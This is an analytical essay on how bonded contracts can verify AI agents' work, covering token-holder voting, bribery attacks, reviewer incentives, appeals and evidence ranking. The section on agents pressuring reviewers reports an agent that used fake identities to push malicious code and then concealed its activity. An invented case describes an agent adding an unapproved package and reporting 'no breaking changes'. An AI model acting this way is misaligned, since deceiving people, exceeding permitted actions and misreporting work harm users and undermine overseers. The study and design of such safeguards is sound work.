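The reviewers in the studies above had little to gain from either verdict. In a bond dispute, they can be offered bribes. An operator about to lose $100 profits from any successful bribe below $100, and a reviewer might earn only about $9 for a ten-minute review. The shop has a similar incentive to bribe the reviewer if it receives the forfeited money. Some blockchain systems try to encourage honest verdicts by having many strangers vote and paying them for agreeing with each other. Developers of agent payment systems have proposed drawing a single evaluator at random.

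### How token holders and jurors vote

UMA is a blockchain service that answers factual questions for other programs. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless a challenger posts an equal bond within a set period, usually two hours to two days. The bond is typically $750, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Challenges are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, on Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA to settle its markets.

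People who have staked UMA's token (deposited it where they can lose it) then vote on the disputed question, and larger stakes carry more votes. Each voter submits a coded vote and reveals it after voting closes, so voters can't copy each other. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts this process at 48 to 96 hours. An answer needs 65% of the vote to win, and voters who chose another answer lose part of their stake.

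Kleros instead draws small juries at random from people who have staked its token. Jurors who vote against the majority lose money to those who voted with it. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) explains that a jury needs such a rule because jurors who earn the same whatever they decide do best by tossing a coin and not reading the case. At that time nobody had measured how often Kleros was wrong, so the paper treated the claim that Kleros juries find the truth as a conjecture.

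### Why voters might tell the truth

Both systems build on SchellingCoin, a design by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders. In the version given in *Accord* (2026), a voter with a stake of h gains δh for voting with the majority and loses δh for voting against it, where δ is the fraction of the stake at risk. The argument that this produces truthful votes needs five premises:

- Voters can't see each other's votes or make binding deals.
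- They care only about the reward and the penalty.
- Finding the true answer costs less than a correct vote earns.
- Each voter expects most of the others to vote for the true answer.
- No voter or group has enough stake to decide the result alone.

If all five premises hold, honest voting pays best. The premise about what others will do comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever stands out. For example, if strangers must all pick the same square from a board with one black square, most will pick the black one. The true answer is supposed to stand out in the same way, but voters can also coordinate on a false answer if they all expect each other to choose it.

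Suppose a voter has $1,000 staked, with 1% at risk. After reading the refund agent's letter, she is 80% sure that it misled the customer, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the majority will agree. Voting "failure" loses her $4 on average, and voting "success" earns her $4. If she votes to maximize her earnings, her opinion of the letter matters only as a clue to what other people will think. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which the judges win by predicting each other's choices. It adds that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer.

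Voters may also vote without reading the file. Suppose they expect 80% of disputes to end in a verdict of failure, and each gains R for voting with the majority or loses R for voting against it. Voting "failure" without reading earns 0.6R on average. Even if the file always revealed how the majority would vote, reading it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.4R. Liu and colleagues value five minutes of checking at $1 and twenty minutes at $4, so R would have to be more than $2.50 for a short file and $10 for a long one. When all five jurors agree, there are no losers to pay the winners, so someone else would have to pay $50, half the refund agent's bond, to give each juror $10.

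UMA's voting power looks too concentrated to assume that nobody can decide a result alone. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. One person can own several wallets, so fewer than 13 people may have controlled those votes.

UMA's designers expect large token holders to vote honestly because a corrupt verdict would lower the price of their own tokens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss doesn't depend on what a voter could gain from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate anyone. They compared the money bet on about 3,000 disputed Polymarket questions with the value of the tokens staked at the time. In 24 cases, the money exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote. This comparison overstates the temptation because an attacker would rarely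 win all the money in a market. However, under UMA's rules, a corrupt majority doesn't lose its stake.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buterin also described the P + ε attack, which can break his own design. Suppose the refund agent failed, and five jurors vote on whether it did. Each juror gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. The agent's operator publicly promises $21 to every juror who votes "success", but only if "failure" wins.

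| A juror's payoff | Most others vote "failure" | Most others vote "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Votes "failure" | $10 | −$10 |
| Votes "success", no bribe | −$10 | $10 |
| Votes "success", with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "success" pays better whichever way most of the others vote. If all five jurors reason like this, "success" wins, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the operator pays nothing. The operator needs only $42 to make the promise credible, because at most two of five jurors can be on the losing side, and it could put the money in a smart contract that pays out automatically. Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because the jurors reveal their votes at the end and the contract can read them.

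*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classifies this attack as theoretical, and it may well fail in practice. If three jurors vote honestly anyway, the operator loses its bond and owes the other two $42. Jurors might also refuse on principle, or because a court that takes bribes would soon have no cases. But the attack shows that the cost of bribing a vote can be far below the voters' total stake.

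### The suit

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. "Yes" would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025 ET" (Protos, *Polymarket suitgate*). Reliable sources also had to confirm it (Mezha, *Zelensky's suit caused a scandal on the Polymarket crypto forecast exchange*), but neither condition defines a suit.

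On 24 June, Zelensky attended a NATO event in a black jacket and trousers that seemed to be of the same cloth, cut less traditionally than a business suit. The BBC and the New York Post called it a suit. Somebody proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and UMA's token holders voted in three successive disputes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, an unofficial account, gives the results:

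| Dispute | "Yes" | "No suit yet" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% |

The market closed as "No" on 8 July, with a trading volume of $242 million. Earlier reports gave lower figures, including almost $58 million in Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* on 3 July. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands, so bettors probably stood to lose much less than $242 million.

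Some of the 93% of voting power behind the "No" result may have belonged to people who thought the outfit was a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reports that UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit, worn to a meeting in Rome, was not a suit. A voter who agreed with the BBC could still expect the others to follow the May ruling, and vote with them to avoid the penalty. Bettors seem to have expected this too. Polymarket Guide reports that "Yes" shares, which would have paid $1 each, never traded above 20 cents during the final dispute.

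Losing bettors suspected manipulation. DL News explains that large token holders could secretly bet on an ambiguous question and then vote for their own side. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told the site that he had seen no evidence of collusion. The wallet figures in *SoK* date from three months later, but if voting power was about as concentrated in July, the 13 largest wallets could not have produced the 93% vote alone. Many smaller holders must then have voted the same way, whether because they agreed, followed the precedent or feared the penalty.

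Polymarket didn't answer The Defiant's request for comment before publication. UMA is a separate organisation, and its voters had previously reached verdicts that Polymarket disagreed with (CoinDesk, *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*).

A later version of the system, the Managed Optimistic Oracle, can restrict who may propose an answer, though Nechepurenko cautions that one can't tell from its documentation which past questions used the restriction. The restriction should reduce careless proposals, which are the most common problem. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 past UMA votes ended in a ruling that the proposal had come too early. But restricting proposers doesn't change who votes on a dispute, so it wouldn't have settled what counts as a suit.

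A market from March 2025 is better evidence than the suit market that a vote can go wrong. It asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and about $7 million was traded on it. According to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed, yet the vote ended in "Yes". According to the headline of a report they cite from The Block, Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" attack by a large UMA holder. Public evidence showed the right answer in this case, whereas careful people could disagree about the suit market.

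### What carries over to a $100 bond

An operator with thousands of similar jobs has much more reason to influence a vote than the size of one bond suggests. Buying control of UMA's vote to save one $100 bond would not be worth the money. But if 10,000 refund letters, each backed by a $100 bond, contain the sentence "We have refunded your purchase", a single ruling on whether it misleads customers could decide what happens to $1 million in bonds. The suit market suggests that voters may follow such a ruling in later cases even if they disagree with it.

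Bonds have an advantage over betting markets because voters can't buy a share in the outcome. To profit from it, they would have to make a deal with the operator or the shop, and someone involved might reveal it. But anyone could look at photographs of Zelensky's outfit, while the refund file contains a customer's name, address and complaint. The shop would have to show this private material to strangers or ask them to vote without it. UMA's usual bond would also be too large for the dispute, since each side would have to post $750 to argue about $100.

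Polymarket's practice of clarifying its rules would also need limits in a bond contract. Nechepurenko matched clarifications by market creators to the formal requests for an answer, and 83% of the matched clarifications came between the request and the first proposed answer. Such clarifications can help bettors who don't know how to read a question, but one that arrives after an agent has sent its letter would change the agent's obligation when it is too late to comply.

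Liu and colleagues propose making manipulation unprofitable by requiring voters to stake enough money on each decision. If an attacker needs 65% of the votes and could gain $100, voters must together put at least $100/0.65, or about $154, at risk. For the $1 million ruling, they would need to risk about $1.54 million. Anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer after the vote. Voters who had supported a wrong answer would lose their stake, which would compensate the victims, but the verdict would stand. This design needs a reviewer who reliably knows the right answer, and Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions, such as the one about the suit. It could therefore protect a vote on whether the $40 arrived, but not on whether a borderline letter was misleading.

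### One evaluator and two conflicts of interest

The escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues leaves the verdict to one evaluator, who may be the client or may secretly work for the operator. A contract can check that two addresses differ, but not whether the same person owns both.

In the forum thread on the standard, developers proposed drawing the evaluator at random from a pool of people who have staked tokens, with larger stakes giving a better chance of selection. Suppose evaluators secretly controlled by the operator hold 10% of the pool, and the other evaluators have an α of 5% and a β of 20%. A cheat would then escape 28% of the time, which raises the smallest bond for the refund job from $60 to only about $67. If the operator's share were 50%, the smallest bond would be $120. New systems are most at risk because their pools are small.

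Random assignment prevents clients from judging their own jobs only if they can't join the pool under another address, though one developer claimed that it prevents this completely. If a client's evaluators held 10% of the stake and always ruled failure, α would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and the largest bond an honest operator accepts would fall from $300 to about $103.

If the draw picks the operator's known address, the developers would draw again, excluding addresses already drawn, and stop after about three attempts. This doesn't help with an address that nobody has linked to the operator, so they suggested a separate service that estimates whether two addresses belong to the same person, perhaps from their wallet histories.

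New evaluators in the test system also had to wait about 24 hours before receiving jobs. The wait stops an operator from creating an evaluator for a job that is already open, but an operator who plans a day ahead can get around it.

An evaluator's stake deters bribery only if the expected loss exceeds the gain from a corrupt verdict. If buying a verdict saves the operator $100, and the system catches one corrupt verdict in four, the evaluator needs more than $400 at risk. If ten jobs share that stake, a corrupt evaluator could sell all ten verdicts and lose the stake only once. Somebody also has to decide whether a wrong verdict was corrupt or only mistaken.

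### Fining reviewers who make honest mistakes

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a way to penalise reviewers without driving out honest ones. Their system divides a language model's reasoning into segments and sends them to programs, language models or people, who vote in secret on whether each segment is sound. Each human reviewer has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which moves up after a correct vote and down after a wrong one. A wrong vote costs the reviewer money only some of the time. The probability of a fine is

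p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

so a reviewer with a good record is less likely to pay for a mistake.

In their example, a correct vote earns 6 units, a fine costs 8, and the probability of a fine after a wrong vote ranges from 20% to 50%. An honest reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. Even if every mistake carried the maximum 50% chance of a fine, this reviewer would earn

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0

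units a segment on average, while a reviewer who always voted wrongly would lose 4.0.

In the long run, an honest reviewer's reputation averages 0.7, so the chance of a fine after a mistake is 29% and average earnings rise to about 3.5 units. The reviewer would still pay about 125 fines over the example's 1,440-segment day. Huang and colleagues calculate a negligible chance that an honest reviewer ends the day with a loss, but this assumes that mistakes are independent, and a reviewer who misunderstood one common rule could do much worse.

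With the same numbers, a reviewer who tosses a coin instead of reading the file is right half the time and earns about 1.6 units a segment. Careful reading adds only 1.9 units, so a reviewer whose cost of reading is higher than that does better by tossing the coin. For a reviewer with a reputation of 0.7, casting one deliberately wrong vote instead of an honest one costs about 5.8 units plus a little reputation. The loss of 4.0 units a segment deters reviewers from always voting wrongly, but it may not deter someone from taking a single large bribe.

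Fines also push honest reviewers towards easy cases. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of payment disputes would earn about 5.2 units on each, while one who is wrong on half of the ambiguous letters would earn no more than the reviewer who tosses a coin. If reviewers can choose their cases, few will choose the letters. The example also assumes that the correct answer is known. If a bond system used the panel's verdict instead, it would fine a reviewer who was right when the others were wrong, and experts disagree often enough for this to matter.

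### Agents that pressure the reviewer

An agent can also try to influence the reviewer without offering money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an example in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by AI agents at a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

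In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so only to complete its task.

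The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some attempts, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI is also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that cybersecurity specialists responded by warning against approvals that depend on one person's judgement. A refund agent could likewise send the reviewer messages from invented customers who say that the letter was clear. The reviewer should therefore contact the customer using details from the shop's records, and not reply to whoever writes in.

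Agents may not need fake identities to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI model increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

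The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. The AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again several months later. That decline would help little in a bond dispute, because the reviewer gives the verdict soon after reading the arguments.

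Neither source includes data on paid adjudicators. The maintainer was one person looking at suspicious code, and one refusal doesn't show how often others would refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy or deciding what to do with £1. They had no payment record or returns policy to consult, heard only one side, and lost nothing by being wrong. Trained reviewers with a complete file might be much harder to persuade.

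For the refund job, a bond between $64 and $100 works if the reviewer misses 15% of failures and wrongly fails 15% of successful jobs. If pressure from agents made the reviewer miss 40% of failures, the smallest bond that deters cheating would rise to $100, and at any higher miss rate no bond would work. Nobody has measured whether real agents could have that much effect.

A contract can still limit the opportunity to sway the reviewer. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI models to about 55 words a message and a human writing speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. The contract could allow the operator and the shop one short written statement each, require a document from the file to support every factual claim, and forbid any other contact with the reviewer.

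## Using the three verifiers together

The three kinds of verifier tend to fail in different cases, so a contract can use all three and assign each to the questions it suits best.

| | State check | Language model judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Whatever the outside system records, such as amounts, statuses and times | The text and evidence in its file, including what a letter means | The same file, plus whatever the reviewer asks for |
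| Direction of its errors | Fails every honest job that falls under a wrong rule, and passes every cheat that fits a gap | Varies by judge, with α from 12% to 73% and β from 1% to 60% in the tests above | Varies by reviewer and standard; maintainers rejected about a third of the code their own projects had accepted |
| Repeatability | Same verdict on saved data, but a new query may differ | Same verdict only with a fixed model version and controlled arithmetic | Two experts often disagree |
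| Cost | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain it | One model call, or many if the judge runs checks | About $9 for a short review and $86 for a long one |
| Delay | Until the outside record settles, which can take days | Usually seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours of work, plus the wait for a reviewer |
| Who can manipulate it | Anyone who can edit the record or the program, or who finds a gap in the rules | Anyone who writes the text it reads or the criteria it applies | Anyone who can bribe, pressure or mislead the reviewer |
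| How to contest a verdict | Fix the bug and rerun the check on saved data | Show what the judge misread, and ask for another judge or a person | Answer the written reasons in front of another reviewer |

### Dividing the refund obligation

For the refund job, each clause has a fairly obvious first verifier.

| Clause | First verifier | Evidence | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the original card | State check | The payment processor's record | A person decides whether the check misread the record |
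| Leave the shipping charge alone | State check | The processor's log of who made each change | A person decides who made the change |
| Send an explanation | State check | The mail provider's record | A person looks for a delivery fault |
| Make the explanation accurate | Language model judge | The mail provider's copy of the letter, the saved returns policy and the refund record | A person reads the file before seeing the judge's verdict |

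*AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent whose developers divided its checks on a similar principle. The agent's actions are irreversible, so they used ordinary code, which the agent can't influence by argument, to enforce every unambiguous limit. For example, the agent can change its own trading rules only if three checks pass.

The bond depends on which verifier the contract assigns to each clause, because cheats gain more from breaking some clauses than others. Suppose the payment check has an α of 1% and misses 2% of thefts, and the judge of the letter has an α of 5% and a β of 20%. An honest job now has to pass both, so α for the whole job is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%, and an honest operator accepts a bond of up to $252.

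An operator that steals the $40 has to pass the payment check, so a $49 bond deters theft even if the judge accepts the letter. An operator that makes the refund but sends a careless letter saves at most the $5 cost of the work. A $7 bond deters that, even though the judge misses a fifth of bad letters. The most accurate verifier should therefore check the clause that is most profitable to break.

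### By type of task

*AgentCity* applies the same idea to whole tasks. When an output has only one correct form, its system compares digital fingerprints. For high-value tasks, it has the work done more than once and compares the results, and it sends contested outputs to people.

These categories overlap, since a task can be both valuable and contested, and some tasks fit none of them. For example, a refund letter has no single correct form, and $40 is not a high value. Even if the shop paid two agents to write the letter, they would word it differently, and somebody would still have to compare the meanings.

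A panel of at least five people hears AgentCity's contested cases. No member can be the only approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, and anyone whose registered address is linked to a participating agent must stand aside. Each member also stakes an equal share of the project's value. The paper calls bribing two-thirds of the panel economically irrational because it calculates that this would cost 67% to 80% of that value. But if five members each stake $20 to decide who keeps a $100 bond, an operator could pay four of them $20 each to cover their lost stakes and still be $20 better off.

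AgentCity's planned experiment replaces the panel with a simulation, so it can't measure how often real people in that role would be wrong.

Another way to choose the verifier is by risk. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026) relies on reputation for low-risk tasks and tests the agent with small jobs before medium-risk tasks. High-risk tasks require records from protected hardware and a log of the agent's tool calls. Reputation is a poor choice for refunds if fake reviews cost a few cents each.

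*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a more detailed protocol for deciding whether an agent met its obligation and what should happen to the money. The protocol scores each job before work starts. The score rises with the agent's authority, the money at risk, the vagueness of the task, the difficulty of undoing the actions, the agent's past problems and the sensitivity of the field. A job with a low score gets one deterministic check, immediate settlement and no deposit. Higher scores add a language model judge, then several verifiers, and finally a human, with longer delays and larger deposits.

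The deposits range from nothing to the full amount at risk. For the refund job, the full amount is $40, but deterring theft takes a $60 bond when α is 5% and β is 20%. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan state that their formal guarantee doesn't cover whether the deposit is large enough.

### By vote

A vote works best when every voter can see the answer. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents in which an escrow contract releases money only after a group of verifiers agree that the agent did the work. They all compare the same record of the agent's actions with the same condition, and their voting method tolerates a limited number of broken or dishonest members, so one lying verifier can't release the money. But if the condition doesn't mention the shipping charge, every honest verifier will approve a refund that included it.

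A majority vote among a state check, a judge and a person is harder to justify. Suppose the refund is correct and the letter is false. The state check doesn't examine the letter, so it always votes for success. If the judge catches 80% of false letters, the person catches 85%, and their errors are independent, the vote finds a failure only when both catch the letter, which happens 68% of the time. β is therefore 32%, compared with 20% for the judge alone and 15% for the person alone. The vote could also clear a theft that the state check had detected, if the judge and the person both accepted the letter as true.

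Tomašev and colleagues suggest that game-theoretic consensus methods could make language model verdicts on complex tasks more robust. They may be right, but the panels of models described earlier added little because their members tended to make the same mistakes.

A stricter rule takes the bond only if both the judge and the person rule failure. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good letters and the person 15%, both wrongly fail the same letter 0.75% of the time. With β at 32%, the bond for the refund job could be anywhere from $67 to $2,000. The person needs to read only the files that the judge has failed, because the agent keeps its bond in every other case.

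### By escalation

Escalation makes use of this by calling in the more expensive verifier only when a party contests a cheap verdict. Take a first verifier with an α of 5% and a β of 20%. Every operator that receives a verdict of failure appeals to a human, who reverses 80% of wrongful forfeitures and 10% of rightful ones. The error rates become:

α = 5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

β = 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%

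Some cheats win their appeals, so the smallest bond that deters cheating rises from $60 to about $63. The largest bond an honest operator accepts rises from $300 to $1,500, because wrongful forfeitures are a fifth as common. In the earlier example of 2,000 jobs, the first verifier's decisions led to 175 forfeitures, 95 of them wrongful. After appeals, 91 remain, 19 of them wrongful, so the wrongful share falls from 54% to 21%.

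Appeals also make some larger jobs possible. For a $400 refund with a $20 fee, the first verifier needed a bond of at least $540, but an honest operator would accept no more than $300. With appeals, any bond between about $570 and $1,500 works.

These results depend on the human reviewer reading the file. The next table assumes that the reviewer sees the first verdict, reads the file in only some appeals, and confirms the verdict in the rest.

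| Share of appeals the reviewer reads | α | β | Workable bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 28% | $63 to $1,500 |
| Half | 3% | 24% | $62 to $500 |
| One in ten | 4.6% | 20.8% | $60 to $326 |

At one in ten, the appeal is nearly worthless, though the parties may still pay full price for it. Even a careful reviewer can repeat the first verifier's mistake if it comes from an error in the file. For example, if the shop submitted the wrong version of its returns policy, the judge and the reviewer will probably both find the letter inaccurate.

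A small charge deters some guilty operators from appealing and adds little to the costs of honest ones. Suppose the operator pays a nonrefundable $9 for a short review. That adds an average of 45 cents to the cost of an honest job and lowers the largest acceptable bond to $1,455. A guilty operator wins only one appeal in ten, so it appeals only if the bond is more than $90.

With an $86 charge, however, an honest operator would accept the wrongful forfeiture of the original $100 bond, because appealing is worth only $80 to it on average, and no sensible operator would use the right of appeal. Operators would appeal only if the bond were above $107.50, and the largest acceptable bond would be about $1,070.

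Returning the charge to operators that win their appeals solves most of this problem. An honest operator then pays the $86 only for the one appeal in five that it loses, so it appeals whenever the bond is more than $21.50, while a guilty operator appeals only when the bond is more than $774. Someone else has to pay for the successful appeals. If all 175 forfeitures in the example went to review, the cost per job would be about 79 cents if each review cost $9, or $7.53 if each cost $86, out of a $20 fee.

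### Will anyone challenge a verdict of success?

An operator that loses its bond knows at once that it has something to appeal. When a bad letter passes, the operator stays silent, so somebody else has to notice the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose a presumption of success, which creates this problem for every delivery.

It's hard to tell in advance which jobs will be contentious, so it's difficult to send only those to a human. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models couldn't predict from a Polymarket question's rules whether somebody would dispute it. The models did closely match the final results of disputes, which suggests that a model could handle a first appeal. But UMA's voters can be wrong, as the minerals market showed, so a model that matches them can be wrong too.

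Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator: A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty*, rely on the profit motive to produce challenges. An agent posts a bond, does the task and publishes the result with its evidence. Anyone can then challenge the result within a set period. If a challenge succeeds, the agent loses its bond and the challenger earns a reward. According to Shi and Joo, challenging is profitable if

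B > F/Pₑ,

where B is the bond, F is the cost of showing that the result is wrong, and Pₑ is the estimated probability that it is wrong. If checking and disputing a refund costs $9 and 5% of refunds are bad, the bond has to exceed $180.

The condition is stricter when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the challenger checks the refund, disputes it only after finding a failure, and has to post a stake equal to the agent's bond. With β at 20%, a challenger who is right wins the bond 80% of the time and loses the stake 20% of the time, so the bond has to exceed $300.

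A bond that deters bad refunds also gives challengers less reason to check. If only 1% of refunds are bad, the original condition requires a bond of $900, and at 0.1% it requires $9,000. Shi and Joo recognise that people may think errors in obscure tasks are too unlikely to be worth checking for, and they suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they don't expect a profit.

Their proof that honesty is the best strategy has another gap. They use Pₑ both for the chance that a result is wrong and for the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. An operator deciding whether to cheat cares about the second. Suppose a challenge costs $9, the bond is $20 and Pₑ is 50% in both senses. The condition holds, since $20 is more than $18, so challenges are profitable. But an operator who cheats loses only $10 on average and gains $45 from the stolen refund and the skipped work, so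 the bond is far too small to make cheating unprofitable.

Cheaper checking would help a great deal. If a language model could check a refund for ten cents, a bond above $10 would make checking worthwhile even if only 1% of refunds were bad. Shi and Joo expect better models to lower the cost of checking.

### Can someone find the error and prove it?

Shi and Joo assume that whenever a result is wrong, at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at a finite cost. This assumption holds for only some of the refund job's failures.

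| Failure | Who could find it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sent the $40 | The customer, or the shop | The processor's record |
| The agent also refunded the shipping charge | The shop | The processor's log |
| The letter misstates the returns policy | Anyone with both documents | The letter and the saved policy |
| The letter leaves a misleading impression | The customer, perhaps weeks later | Nothing conclusive, because careful reviewers may disagree |
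| The agent ignored an instruction given by phone | The employee who gave it | A recording, if there is one |

Letting strangers challenge the work adds little here, since they can't see the customer's letter or the shop's records. Shi and Joo's examples include open-source code and smart contracts, where anyone can inspect the work and reproduce a fault. They advise restricting the system to tasks whose errors someone can realistically demonstrate. In the refund job, only payment errors and plain misstatements of policy meet that standard.

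Their system also lets people appeal repeatedly. After a verifier rules, a new challenge period opens. A different challenger can post a bond against the ruling, and another verifier hears the dispute. The process stops when a ruling goes unchallenged. A verifier whose ruling is overturned can lose its own bond.

Repeated appeals don't make the last verdict more accurate unless later verifiers are better or see more evidence. If every verifier has a β of 20% and the parties appeal until a fixed last round, a guilty operator still keeps its bond 20% of the time. But if only one side can afford to continue, it gains the same advantage as a party that can rerun a judge until it gets the verdict it wants.

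Shi and Joo put more of the verifiers' deposits at risk in each further round, and they would let hard disputes move to a more secure system. For a bond contract, two rounds may be enough if both parties can afford the second round and its reviewer is better than the first verifier.

### Challenging a model before the same model

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper appeal for markets where traders submit evidence as well as bets. A language model judge decides whether to accept a piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Traders then have a limited time to bid for the right to dispute the decision by offering to stake money. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the same judge rules again, given the whole history. The bidder gets the stake back with a small reward if the judge reverses its decision, and loses the stake otherwise.

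This procedure can correct a judge that overlooked a document. It is less likely to correct one that misunderstands the rule, because the same model will read the rule again. Hossain and colleagues argue that only a trader who knows the judge erred can expect a profit. But the second ruling depends on what persuades the judge. With a $100 stake and a $10 reward, a challenger needs more than a 90% chance of winning to expect a profit, so someone who is right may stay silent unless they can convince the model. A skilled writer with a bad case may be more willing to challenge, particularly if a bond is at stake as well as the reward.

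Copying the auction into a bond contract would create another problem, because only the winning bidder argues the case. An operator whose bad work had passed could bid under another name, win the right to dispute the verdict, and submit a weak argument. If that cost a $60 stake and saved a $100 bond, the operator would be $40 ahead. A bond contract should let the client challenge the verdict without outbidding anyone.

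Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains a central point of failure, and they expect better models to reduce the risk. They designed the procedure for market evidence, so it hasn't yet been used to settle a dispute about an agent's work.

### Ranking evidence by its source

RAILS addresses unreliable judges by limiting the evidence their verdicts can rest on. It sorts evidence into six classes, from weakest to strongest.

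| Class | Example for the refund job |
|---|---|
| The agent's unsupported word | A summary claiming a $40 refund |
| The agent's signed word | A log with the agent's digital signature |
| A witness's signed statement | A shop employee's account of seeing the refund |
| A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | The payment processor's receipt |
| A record from protected hardware | The processor's page, fetched by a program that its owner can't alter |
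| A mathematical proof | A proof that a program computed the refund correctly |

Witness statements and outside receipts have the same neighbours in the ranking, but neither outranks the other, because they establish different things.

Before work starts, the parties agree on the minimum class of evidence for each kind of decision. Each verifier then returns a verdict and lists the evidence it relied on. A verdict takes the class of the weakest evidence on its list and is discarded if that class is below the minimum. The remaining verifiers vote, with more weight given to those that have been reliable before.

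The weakest-item rule stops a verifier from making an agent's claim look well supported by listing a good receipt beside it, but it can also disqualify a reviewer for considering more evidence. A reviewer who relies on both a witness's statement and a processor's receipt gets the highest class that neither item falls below, which is the agent's own signed word. If the contract requires an outside receipt, this reviewer has no vote, while someone who read only the receipt does. A reviewer who relied on the operator's explanation would also lose the vote, although giving the operator a chance to explain is one of the better reasons for using a human.

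### A misled judge and a careless reviewer

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate the protocol with an invented case. A company called Acme hires a coding agent to fix a fault that charges customers twice. The fee is $1,500 and the agent's side posts $500. The contract forbids adding outside software packages without approval and requires evidence from protected hardware before Acme pays.

The agent fixes the fault but adds a package without asking. Its report reads "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Six verifiers examine the work:

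| Verifier | Verdict | Evidence it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Check that changes stayed in the permitted files | Pass | Record of code changes |
| Check for new packages | Fail | Record of code changes and the package list |
| Check of test results | Pass | Test log and security scan |
| Language model judge | Pass | Code changes, task description and the agent's report |
| Check of the agent's authority | Pass | Record of code changes |
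| Human reviewer | Pass | Record of code changes |

The judge accepted the agent's report and marked its verdict as relying on that report, so the protocol gives the verdict no weight. The result is that the agent did the work but broke a rule. Acme pays $1,300 and keeps $200 towards removing the package, and the $500 stays locked during a 24-hour appeal period.

Excluding the misled judge didn't decide the outcome, although De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present this as a case where the minimum standard stopped that judge from causing a bad settlement. Four of the other five verifiers also passed the work, so an ordinary majority with equal weights would still have cleared it. The violation counted because, in the example, one failed package check is enough to establish that the agent broke the rules. Acme was protected by dividing the obligation into clauses and assigning this one to a program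 that could check it.

The human reviewer made the same mistake as the judge. The reviewer relied on the record of code changes, which is strong evidence, but failed to notice the package in it. The protocol still gave the verdict full weight, because it ranks the evidence and doesn't account for how carefully the reviewer read it.

The division works better in a second invented case. A shopping agent has to buy a 100-watt charger for no more than $60, and orders a 65-watt one for $45. The payment is authorised and the merchant ships what the agent ordered, so the payment network detects no problem. A check compares the product's specification with the obligation and finds the failure. It can do this only because the user wrote the wattage into the obligation. If the agent had drafted the obligation and specified 65 watts, every check would have passed.

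### A sound settlement can rest on a wrong verdict

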